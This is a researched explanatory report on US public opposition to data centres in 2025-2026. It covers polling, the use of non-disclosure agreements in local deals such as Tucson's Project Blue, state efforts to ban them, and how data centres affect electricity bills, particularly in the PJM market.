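Dislike of AI can't explain why opposition grew so fast in 2026. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Frequent AI users were more hopeful about AI than people who never used it, but nearly as many opposed a local data centre (60%, against 64% of non-users). Concern about AI also crosses party lines, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate it.

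Attitudes to AI affect how people judge data centres. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres, reports an August survey of 2,007 adults by the polling firm Public First. Respondents supported data centres for online banking, video and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but opposed those for training AI models by 33% to 31%. When the purpose was AI training rather than these other services, support dropped from 41% to 29% among Democratic voters and from 54% to 46% among Republicans, where it was still well ahead of opposition.

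The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which considers data centres essential to national security, ran a randomised experiment comparing them with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but used the data centre to judge the whole AI industry. Change Research found a weaker effect. Mentioning AI raised national opposition only from 51% to 55% and made almost no difference locally.

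Trump's name may also affect the answers. In POLITICO's January poll, 49% of Harris voters supported building more data centres in the United States, but only 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI by building them. The second question mentioned both Trump and AI, so the poll can't show how much of the difference was due to each.

### Reasons, and promises

When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Among supporters, 55% cited jobs. ARI instead gave voters a list of worries, and 53% were very concerned about electricity bills, 50% about deals made without public input, 49% about water and 42% about noise.

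Republicans and Democrats don't give equal weight to every reason for their opposition. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's environmental impact in a September poll by AP-NORC and EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. A year earlier, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* had found a 13-point party gap on this concern, the smallest for any industry it tested. But the parties are less unified than the PBS title suggests. In Gallup's March poll, 56% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about the environmental impact of AI data centres.

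Electricity and water seem to unite the two parties more. A Pew survey found that similar shares of both parties call data centres a major reason for higher power bills, according to techyes' *43 percent of Americans blame data centers*. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults in June. Opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most often, while "environment" was more common among Democrats.

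People see some benefits too. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January, a much larger sample than in most polls. According to SSRS's (2026) summary of the results, 25% thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs, while 15% thought they were mostly bad. Only 6% thought they were mostly good for home energy costs, while 38% thought they were mostly bad.

A promise or a price can shift opinion a long way:

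- **Higher bills.** In POLITICO's January poll, a $25 rise in the monthly energy bill left only 39% of those likely to support a local data centre still in favour.
- **Cleaner power.** In Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026), voters opposed data centres run on fossil fuels by 16 points but supported those run on clean energy by 25. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy.
- **Repayment.** Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, asked about data centres with clear rules to reimburse communities for water and electricity use. Support was 43% and opposition 41%, with 50% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats in favour.
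- **Water.** The Rainey Center, a policy group, recorded a net shift of 31 points towards support after telling voters that modern data centres recycle water.
- **Cash.** The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only more than $1 million.

Several of these organisations were testing arguments that they or their clients wanted to use. Respondents also heard the promise without hearing why the company might not keep it, as they might from a neighbour at a public meeting. The results are therefore better evidence that opinions can change than that a developer could change them this much.

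### Age, region and the countryside

Young people were the most opposed in several summer polls, though Gallup had found no meaningful difference by age in March. Annenberg put opposition at 70% among adults under 30 and 57% among those 65 and over. In Pennsylvania, eight in ten of the youngest likely voters opposed building data centres. In Gallup's poll, 55% of women and 43% of men were strongly opposed.

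Gallup found more opposition in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%), so the resistance isn't concentrated in Democratic regions. It found no real difference between city and rural residents, but Heatmap found support for a moratorium almost 10 points higher among rural voters than among others. These findings could both be true if rural people oppose a local data centre about as often as city people but feel more urgency about stopping new ones.

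Poll results differ most on how opposition varies with education. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, 79% of people with postgraduate degrees were opposed, compared with only 37% of those with a high school education. Gallup found almost the same level of opposition among college graduates as among people with no more than a high school education.

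### The trend since 2025

Opposition has risen quickly in every poll that repeated a question. In March 2025, Change Research found that 65% of voters supported building data centres nationally and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, 36% supported it and 53% opposed it. In August 2025, Heatmap's pollster found 43% of the public in favour of a local data centre and 42% against. A year later 75% were against, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Emerson found that local opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

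Opposition kept rising into the autumn. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported in late October that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* surveyed 1,045 likely voters from 15 to 17 November and found 57% opposed, up from 52% in July.

It is less clear whether the parties are moving apart. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that the gap between Harris and Trump voters had grown from 7 points in January to 20, because opposition rose among both but much faster among Harris voters. But in Change Research's polls, the party gap in support for building data centres nationally was 23 points in December 2025 and about the same in April.

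### How much voters care

Because majorities in both parties are opposed, a county board can probably refuse a data centre without angering most of its Republican or Democratic voters. But those voters may not work together, agree on a remedy, or choose a candidate over the issue.

Viral Trends Report (2026) says data centre construction came last when POLITICO asked people in January to pick up to three top issues facing the country. 17% expected it to play a role in the November elections, compared with 30% of those living within a mile of a data centre. In Emerson's July poll, the leading issues were threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) and healthcare (13%). Some voters angry about their electricity bills may have answered "the economy".

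People give the issue more weight when asked about it directly. In a May survey of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026), 26% called candidates' views on data centres very important to their vote and 45% somewhat important. Such questions tend to exaggerate an issue's influence because respondents don't have to rank it against others. In POLITICO's October poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, and 36% said the same of a Republican. Yet less than two weeks before the election, 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood.

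## Why does secrecy cause so much anger?

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's July poll, deals made without public input worried nearly as many voters as electricity bills did. Officials have often been negotiating under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for a year or more before residents hear about a project. Residents then have a few weeks to judge the company's promises before a vote, or they hear about the project after the vote.

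Residents of Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, heard about a $3.6 billion data centre only after the local development board had approved it on 23 April, with little discussion. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) described a town hall in a gym in June, where officials and the developer, Applied Digital, faced an angry crowd. They said an outside study had found that the data centre's environmental impact would be negligible, then admitted that they would not release it. People booed, and some shouted "They signed an NDA!" The board's director, Ralph Hennessy, later dismissed the protesters as a "vocal minority". He may have been right about their numbers, since town halls attract the people who are most upset, but the protesters had no way to check the study.

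### How officials come to sign

A company looking for a site usually starts by asking a town about electricity, water, sewers and roads without giving its name. If it likes the answers, it asks officials to sign an NDA and tells them who it is only after they sign, according to Mike Fina of the Oklahoma Municipal League (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). When the development firm Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask for an NDA, the city agreed within five minutes, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune.

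The NDAs vary widely. In Claremore, Oklahoma, even their existence was confidential. Sand Springs, in the same state, made clear that its NDA did not override the open records law. But the city had to warn the company before answering a records request, so that the company could argue for an exemption. Jeremy Telman, who teaches contract law at Oklahoma City University, said that public bodies can't sign away their duties under that law. However, the law allows private talks until a project needs a public decision, and residents are unlikely to request records about a project they have never heard of.

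Code names make a project harder to notice, as do shell companies, which act for another business without revealing it. The NDAs in Boyce referred to "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Quartz (2026) reported that a firm called Willowbend Capital filed permit applications on behalf of Google, whose name did not appear in the public filings.

Some details stay hidden even after a project is public. According to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills* (2025), confidentiality in filings with state utility commissions keeps the public from seeing the full extent of electricity use and costs.

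### Project Blue, from first contact to disclosure

In Tucson, Arizona, officials knew about a very large data centre for about two years before the public did. By 2023, county administrators were emailing a property investment firm about it, according to the local news site Arizona Luminaria. Two county memos from that year named Amazon Web Services as the future user, the Arizona Daily Star reported. An early NDA required the county to keep Amazon's role secret for at least five years or until the project was built, according to Construction Reporter's *Controversial Project Blue in Arizona Has Amazon Connection, Says Report*.

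In June 2024 the county signed an NDA with what one official called the "business prospect" behind Project Blue. The NDA was to last 18 months, and either side could extend it, according to the Arizona Daily Star. One of the county's agreements barred the county from telling its own staff who the end user was, unless the law required it. If anyone requested that information under the open records law, the county had to give the business 10 days' notice so it could seek a court order, Arizona Luminaria (2025) found.

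On 17 June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted three to two to sell and rezone 290 acres of public land for the project. The county's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) named the developer, Beale Infrastructure, and put the investment at more than $3.6 billion, but the county still had not told the public about Amazon's involvement. Supervisor Matt Heinz, who voted for the sale, later said the NDA had made it very difficult for policymakers and the public to get important information.

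Arizona Luminaria identified Amazon on 21 July, nearly five weeks after the vote, according to the news stories listed in *Project Blue coverage Summer 2025*. Tucson had to annex the site before it could supply the water, but in August the city council voted to stop the annexation. Beale went ahead outside the city limits. In December the state's utility regulator approved an electricity agreement by four votes to one, and Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that the project was about to clear its last political obstacles.

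The county changed its rules in September 2025. According to Heinz, it must now disclose all the details of a project, including the end user, 90 days before the supervisors vote. Under that rule, residents would have known Amazon's name by about 19 March, three months before the land sale.

### How common are NDAs?

The best count of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) comes from Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. Sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby, both of the University of Mary Washington, sent freedom of information requests to every locality there with a proposed or existing data centre. They found at least one NDA with a data centre company in 25 of 31 localities, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

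News reports have sometimes wrongly described the 31 localities as 31 projects or 31 officials. A county with ten data centres and one NDA counts the same in this study as a county with one of each, so the share of projects under an NDA could be well below 81%. The study could also have missed some agreements, because it depended on local governments handing them over. King George County was "largely unresponsive" in the first round of requests, according to FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*.

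Evidence from other states also makes it likely that NDAs are normal for large data centres. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that, for most of the proposals, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that NDAs covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about data centres more than a year before the public did. These reports cover only a small share of the roughly 1,500 data centres that companies are planning, so they don't give a national rate.

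NDAs were common in other industries long before the AI boom. Claremore's city manager, John Feary, recalled that the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A had asked for one while looking for a site. Bonds accepted that NDAs were common, but thought they mattered much more for a development that could use as much energy as a whole county.

### Which details need to be secret, and for how long?

Some of the reasons developers and officials give for NDAs are reasonable. Feary said a company may be choosing among dozens of sites and doesn't want competitors to know where it is looking. Cities often spend months or years in talks with companies that never build anything, so announcing every enquiry could start a fight over a project that would never happen.

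Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said NDAs protect officials who might otherwise break insider trading rules without realising it, because the company is publicly traded and plans for a new campus can count as inside information. In Tucson, a business leader named McCusker said the developer also didn't want its employees to learn that it might relocate some of them, according to This Is Tucson.

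The Uptime Institute (2026), an industry research and advisory body, wrote that secrecy can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. That is a poor reason for a town to sign an NDA, because its own taxpayers may end up paying for the developer's better deal.

Most of these reasons apply only to some details, and most expire before construction starts:

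| Detail | Reason to keep it private | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| The land a company wants | Owners would raise their prices | Once the company has options on the land |
| The company's name | Rivals, employees or share traders could act on the news | When the company announces the project, which it can do before a vote |
| Tax breaks on offer | Rival towns could bid higher | Before elected officials vote on them |
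| Total water and power use | Rivals could estimate how much computing the company plans | Before officials agree to supply it |
| Equipment designs and security plans | Rivals could copy them, or intruders could use them | Possibly never |

Few residents are asking for the equipment designs. The dispute is mainly about the other four rows of the table, where the case for long secrecy is weak. Telman said a data centre's location is "just a plan" that a company would rather not disclose, not a trade secret. Mark Thomas of the Oklahoma Press Association accepted that negotiations may need to be confidential for a while, but thought officials should never be able to hide how much tax money they are giving away.

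Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". She also said that NDAs make officials "more forthcoming", because companies will share more information with more people once those people have signed. This is plausible for the officials. At least five state senators signed NDAs about the Boyce project and may well have known more about it as a result, but their constituents did not.

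Kenny Havard, the president of West Feliciana Parish, near Boyce, chose not to sign any NDAs for a $10 billion data centre that is now under construction. The parish put the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the full contract on its website. One case can't show that every company would accept such terms, but Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, the first big technology company to do so, according to the property news site Bisnow.

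Tucson is a less clear test. The company behind Project Blue had reportedly warned that it would withdraw if its name became public. The name became public, and the project continued. But by October Beale said it had no agreement with Amazon, so the warning may have been genuine even though another developer was willing to continue.

### Why left and right object to the same thing

People who disagree about whether a data centre is a good idea can still object to a secret deal. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who streamed the Boyce meeting online, accepted that "we have to have these things" and hoped they would bring local jobs. He heard rumours about the project in late 2025, but officials refused to answer questions about it. "The information should have been available before decisions were made, not after," he said.

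Jim Shaw, a Republican in Oklahoma's House of Representatives, called NDAs for public officials "antithetical to public service". Shaw wanted the state to attract employers with competitive taxes and regulation instead. Deanna Noël of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that often campaigns against corporate power, made a similar criticism, telling Spotlight PA (2026) that an official who has to sign an NDA just to learn about a proposal is "suddenly accountable to the corporation".

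People on the left and right can both want the documents behind data-centre deals published without agreeing on the role of government. Those who want a smaller state see a secret tax break as officials using public money to favour one company. Those who want the state to restrain large companies object that an NDA gives a company power over officials. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against monopolies, combines these complaints, arguing that data centres take public subsidies while NDAs prevent officials from revealing who will use the buildings.

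Secrecy also makes people less likely to believe answers to their other complaints. In Boyce, the company promised a closed-loop cooling system that would use less water. That may be accurate, but the company was also withholding the environmental study. Many Americans already had little trust in the industry. In one survey, only 7% of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives, according to Grist's *‘Real, Actual Villains’*.

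Openness doesn't end the opposition. Residents of West Feliciana can read the whole contract, which lets them argue about the actual figures, but they still worry about water, electricity, noise and the company's tax incentives.

### Attempts to ban NDAs

Politicians in both parties have tried to ban these agreements, mostly without success. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, reported that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against them by 21 August 2026, but only Delaware's had passed a legislature. Miller attributed the difficulty to significant opposition from business groups.

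A Delaware bill would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide plans for data centres of 100 megawatts or more. It passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). LegiScan listed it as "enrolled", the stage before a governor signs or vetoes a bill.

Florida's Senate included a ban in a data centre bill supported by the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, but the House removed it on 11 March, two days before the session was due to end. The House sponsor, the Republican Griff Griffitts, said companies had proprietary information to protect while choosing sites, according to WUSF's *Florida House weakens transparency requirement in data center bill, sends to Senate* (2026). Technology companies had pressed for the change for weeks, and the White House had reportedly also contacted the House to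 oppose too much regulation of AI.

DeSantis signed the weaker version in May. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) lets companies ask economic development agencies to keep their plans confidential for up to 12 months. Data centre companies can't ask for another 12 months, as other businesses can. The limit is still shorter than two NDAs in Tucson, one due to last 18 months and the other at least five years.

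In Pennsylvania, a ban on NDAs between data centre developers and municipalities seemed likely to fail despite support from both parties. KYW Newsradio's *Pa. bill would prohibit NDAs between data center developers and municipalities* reported that the state House passed a bill from Joe Ciresi, a Democrat, with 171 votes. Around the start of October, a Senate committee approved a similar bill from Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican. But on 22 October, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) listed data centres among the issues lawmakers were about to leave unresolved. Governor Shapiro had already banned NDAs in his August order, but only for agencies under his control (Spotlight PA, 2026). Township boards, which are often the first to hear from a developer, can still sign them.

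Other bills had similar trouble:

- **Minnesota.** A House committee sent a bipartisan bill sponsored by Emma Greenman, a Democrat, to the House floor in March, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*. By Miller's count, it had not passed the legislature by late August.
- **Oklahoma.** Shaw's bill to stop elected and appointed officials from signing NDAs in their public work never received a hearing.
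- **New Jersey.** The state Senate passed a ban in October, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reported, but it needed the other chamber's approval too.

States may hesitate to give up NDAs because companies can still negotiate in private elsewhere. Each state then has a reason to keep NDAs, even if all states would get better deals without them.

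Lawmakers have found it easier to require companies to disclose particular facts. Another Oklahoma law, written by two Republicans, requires developers of data centres that use 75 megawatts or more to notify neighbours and local officials within 60 days of buying land. Neighbours may therefore hear earlier than they otherwise would, but only after the sale. Developers who don't comply face a fine of $1,500 a day, according to Murphy's *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*.

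Utah now requires operators of certain large data centres to report on their water use before construction and every year afterwards. From 2027, some Virginia water suppliers must report how much they deliver to data centres, according to Debtwire Municipals' *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026). Pennsylvania passed a requirement to report energy use, but environmentalists cited in Huangpu's *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched* (2026) said it had little substance.

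A federal law could stop states from competing through secrecy, but the bills in Congress have made little progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Data Center NDAs Act* (2026), from the Michigan Republican Tom Barrett, would apply only to members of Congress, who seldom decide where a data centre goes. The House's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), from the New Jersey Democrat LaMonica McIver, would help residents more by requiring developers to disclose certain information before they build. Another proposal would stop courts from enforcing some NDAs against elected officials, according to PolicyRisk's *No Harm Data Centers Act*. E&E News' *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* reported that in July no data centre bill in Congress had the backing of party leaders.

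## Do data centres raise other people's electricity bills?

Data centres have raised other people's electricity bills in at least one large region, the 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois that buy power through the PJM market. The evidence that they have raised bills nationally is weaker, and in some states large new customers may have held bills down. Storms, wildfires, old equipment and the price of natural gas explain much of the increase in bills since 2019.

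### How one customer can change everyone's bill

An electricity bill pays for the power itself, for enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, and for the grid that delivers the power. A new data centre can affect all three costs.

Grid operators generally run the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand grows. In wholesale markets, the last plant they need usually sets the price for all of them. The effect can be strongest near the new customer, where the lines are most crowded. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) cites data that link proximity to data centres with local wholesale price increases of up to 20%, compared with areas more than 150 miles away. This Columbia University research review received funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

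Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every winning plant in an area receives the same price. A fairly small increase in demand can therefore raise what customers pay for all the plants, including some that have run for decades.

New lines and substations can also raise bills. A data centre usually pays for its own connection, but it may also need stronger lines many miles away. Utilities often classify these as improvements for everybody and divide the cost among all ratepayers. They also earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them a reason to build more. According to an analysis in the Columbia review, customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centres.

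The last effect benefits other customers. Poles, wires and substations cost about the same to maintain however much electricity flows through them, so a large new customer can take on part of the cost that existing customers have been paying.

### The same upgrade, paid for in two ways

Suppose a utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 20 million megawatt-hours. If everyone pays the same rate, the rate is $50 per megawatt-hour. A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the national average, pays $500 for the grid.

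A 500-megawatt data centre now arrives and uses 4 million megawatt-hours a year. It needs new lines and a substation costing $500 million, which the utility recovers at $50 million a year. This raises the yearly cost of the grid to $1.05 billion. If the utility spreads that cost over all 24 million megawatt-hours its customers use, each megawatt-hour carries a charge of $43.75. The household then pays about $438 a year, of which $21 is for the upgrade. If the data centre pays for the whole upgrade on top of its ordinary share of the grid, the household pays $417.

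The household saves money either way, so the dispute is over $21 a year. With a $3 billion upgrade, it matters much more who pays:

| Who pays for the upgrade | Household's yearly grid cost, $500 million upgrade | Household's yearly grid cost, $3 billion upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: no data centre and no upgrade | $500 | $500 |
| All customers | $438 | $542 |
| The data centre | $417 | $417 |
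| All customers, and the data centre never opens | $525 | $650 |

With these numbers, spreading the cost raises household bills once the upgrade costs more than $2 billion. The example is favourable to data centres because it leaves out any increase in the price of power. Large customers also usually pay less per unit for the grid than households do, which would shrink the saving.

Researchers disagree about which row of the table is closest to reality. One study that Rivera Rivota and colleagues reviewed found that hyperscale centres in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or could pay more than it cost to serve them. For a typical 100-megawatt centre, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025, or $3.40 per household if shared among a million households. The estimate was more favourable for the Californian utility PG&E, whose grid runs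 at only 45% of its capacity. Each extra gigawatt of data centres there might cut household bills by 1% to 2%, but only if regulators make the data centres pay for their own upgrades at the start.

Another report in the same review doubted that they would. Many data centres buy power under confidential contracts, often at a discount, so consumer advocates often can't check whether the price covers the utility's costs. Utilities are also building equipment meant to last 40 or 50 years for an industry whose needs are hard to predict even five years ahead. If the demand disappears, regulators can make the remaining customers pay for the equipment.

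### What happened in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for 67 million people in an area that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. In its capacity auctions, it forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and pays power plants to commit to supplying the total. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in mid-2024 to $329 for the year beginning in mid-2026.

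The price would have gone even higher without a limit that PJM agreed with the region's governors. Rivera Rivota and colleagues put the uncapped price in the December 2025 auction at nearly $530. In July 2026 the price reached the limit again, at $325, according to PJM (2026). PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at that price, for a total of $16.4 billion over a year. Customers will pay less than that total because some suppliers own power plants or have already fixed their prices by contract.

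The best estimate of the data centres' share comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's market for unfair pricing. Monitoring Analytics (2025), a complaint to federal regulators, separated the effect of existing and expected data centres from the auction's other problems. For the July 2026 auction, the company estimated that data centres had added $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Over four auctions, they added $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

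Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive's coverage of the monitor's report. About $6.2 billion of that was for unbuilt data centres that might open by the year the auction covered. Households can therefore pay more because of a data centre before it uses any electricity, and even if it never opens.

The effect of this on household bills is less certain. According to the monitor's figures, data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale price from January to July 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). An average American home would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. The figure covers only the capacity market, not any effect on transmission costs or the price of the power itself. PJM estimated that a single auction, in July 2025, would raise some customers' bills by 1.5%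 to 5% and might lower bills in a few areas (Energy Central, 2025).

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on energy and data centres, puts the rise in PJM power bills at about 20% and thinks the main cause is the way PJM designs its auctions, rather than data centres. Its paper *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model that PJM uses to decide how many power plants it needs, and estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission says bills rose because new demand, particularly from data centres, arrived while old power plants were closing and new ones were slow to open.

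These explanations can all be true. The monitor's estimate compares costs with and without data centres, and a badly designed auction would make the difference larger. Households pay the same bill whatever the cause, but a pause on data centres wouldn't fix the auction's design.

High prices are meant to encourage companies to build power plants, but so far very few have done so. The July auction attracted about 525 megawatts of new supply, including 208 megawatts from improvements to existing plants, Utility Dive reported. The total is about half of what the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw.

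Doubts about the forecasts grew in the autumn. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 megawatts to cover a shortage, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If the lower forecasts are right, PJM's customers have been paying for a lot of demand that won't arrive on time. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

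### Why the national picture looks different

Average US electricity prices have risen only slightly faster than inflation. They rose 2.6% more than inflation in 2025 and were 3% higher in real terms than in 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). Household rates rose more than business rates, by 33% between 2019 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industry. Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out that people also tend to compare this month's bill with an old one without adjusting for inflation.

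Real electricity prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. States where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 generally had smaller price increases, or real decreases, as would be expected when fixed costs are spread over more electricity. The research firm Rhodium Group also found that demand growth was associated with lower prices nationally, but it thought PJM was an exception because planned data centres had already pushed prices up there.

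This is good evidence against the idea that growth always raises bills. It is weaker evidence that data centres lower bills, because companies that use a lot of electricity prefer to build where it is cheap. Most of the period also came before the largest AI projects, when many grids still had spare capacity. In Virginia and Texas, both centres of the industry, real prices fell in earlier years but rose in 2025, although one year is not enough to settle the question.

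### Storms, old wires and fuel

Rivera Rivota and colleagues conclude that fuel prices, maintenance, government mandates and spending on the grid affected electricity prices more than growth in demand did between 2019 and 2025. Utilities' yearly investment in local poles and wires rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, mainly to replace old equipment and protect against extreme weather. About 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old.

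Some local costs are much larger than any attributed to data centres. In California, wildfires add roughly 4 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour, about four times what the monitor's figure for PJM works out to. Repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost the average household served by Central Maine Power about $20 a month. People in California or Maine who blame data centres for the whole increase in their bills are therefore mostly wrong, though Virginians have a better case.

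Natural gas produces 43% of America's electricity, so its price affects bills almost everywhere. When gas became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, utilities passed the cost on through fuel charges. Bills fell more slowly when gas became cheaper again. Any increase in fuel costs from the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, would reach households in the same way. But LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) only covers prices through 2025, so it can't show how much the war has added to bills.

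Nobody has a reliable national figure for data centres' share of recent increases. Even in PJM, the monitor's 9% is their share of the total wholesale price, and their share of the increase must be larger. According to the monitor's annual report, capacity costs, the part of the price that data centres most clearly affected, grew from 6.5% of PJM's total wholesale costs in 2024 to about 16% in 2025 (Utility Dive, 2026).

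### Who gets power, and who loses it first

Shortages are a separate concern from prices. The July auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of the supply it wants for the year beginning in mid-2028. That leaves a reserve of 14.7% above expected peak demand, compared with a target of about 20%, which is meant to keep forced power cuts to about one every ten years. PJM said that missing the target raises the risk of power cuts but doesn't mean they will happen. The last two auctions were the first in its history in which the whole region fell short.

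New power plants take an average of five years to connect to the grid, and a major transmission line can take ten, much longer than it takes to build a data centre. PJM has a queue for new power plants but none for large new customers, and relies on utilities to tell it how much demand to expect (PJM, 2026). This makes the same project more likely to be counted twice, a risk PJM acknowledged in its 2025 annual report. In that report, PJM expected data centres to add up to 30 gigawatts of demand by 2030, compared with the region's record demand of 165 gigawatts, set in 2006.

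The market monitor wanted large customers to wait until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) denied its complaint, RTO Insider reported. In June 2026 FERC did order other grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones, according to the National Law Review. FERC suggested defining "large" as a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts (FERC, 2026). In November PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

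In July PJM proposed a register of large users whose supply it could cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Data centres that brought their own new power supply would have been safer from cuts. Many opponents of data centres would probably have liked the plan, because it gave homes priority over data centres. But on 9 October FERC rejected most of it (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC thought the plan interfered with the states' authority and might discriminate unfairly between customers.

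The decision left PJM without the general rule it had wanted. Some data centres next to power plants can choose a cheaper service under which they lose grid power before other customers do, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. This option suits a data centre with its own generators better than one that depends on the grid.

A large, sudden drop in data centres' demand can also make the grid unstable, because power plants must match demand from moment to moment. Operators have seen the demand from AI training fall from 450 megawatts to 7 in 36 seconds.

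### Making data centres pay

The most common remedy is a large-load tariff, a set of electricity terms meant to make very large customers pay the costs they cause. It can require a data centre to pay for its own grid upgrades, or to keep paying for power it ordered but doesn't use. In the worked example, the tariff would move the household from the second row of the table to the third, and protect it from the fourth. Oregon now requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries. Delaware paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it wrote its own tariff.

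These tariffs have two weaknesses. Regulators may find it hard to show that a new line serves only one data centre, because the line carries electricity from many plants to many customers. A state tariff also has little effect on regional prices. Delaware could make every data centre within its borders pay in full, and its households would still pay more if data centres in Virginia raised the price in PJM's auction.

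PJM has tried to address the regional problem through its proposed extra purchase of power, which would offer power plants contracts of up to 15 years. FERC held up the first version in September over concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Under the amended plan, buying would start on 1 March 2027, and each area would pay according to the growth in its large customers' demand (PJM, 2026). But PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in each area, and state regulators would have a large say in whether data centres or other customers ultimately paid. When PJM first proposed the purchase, it acknowledged that the plan would work only if states protected their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

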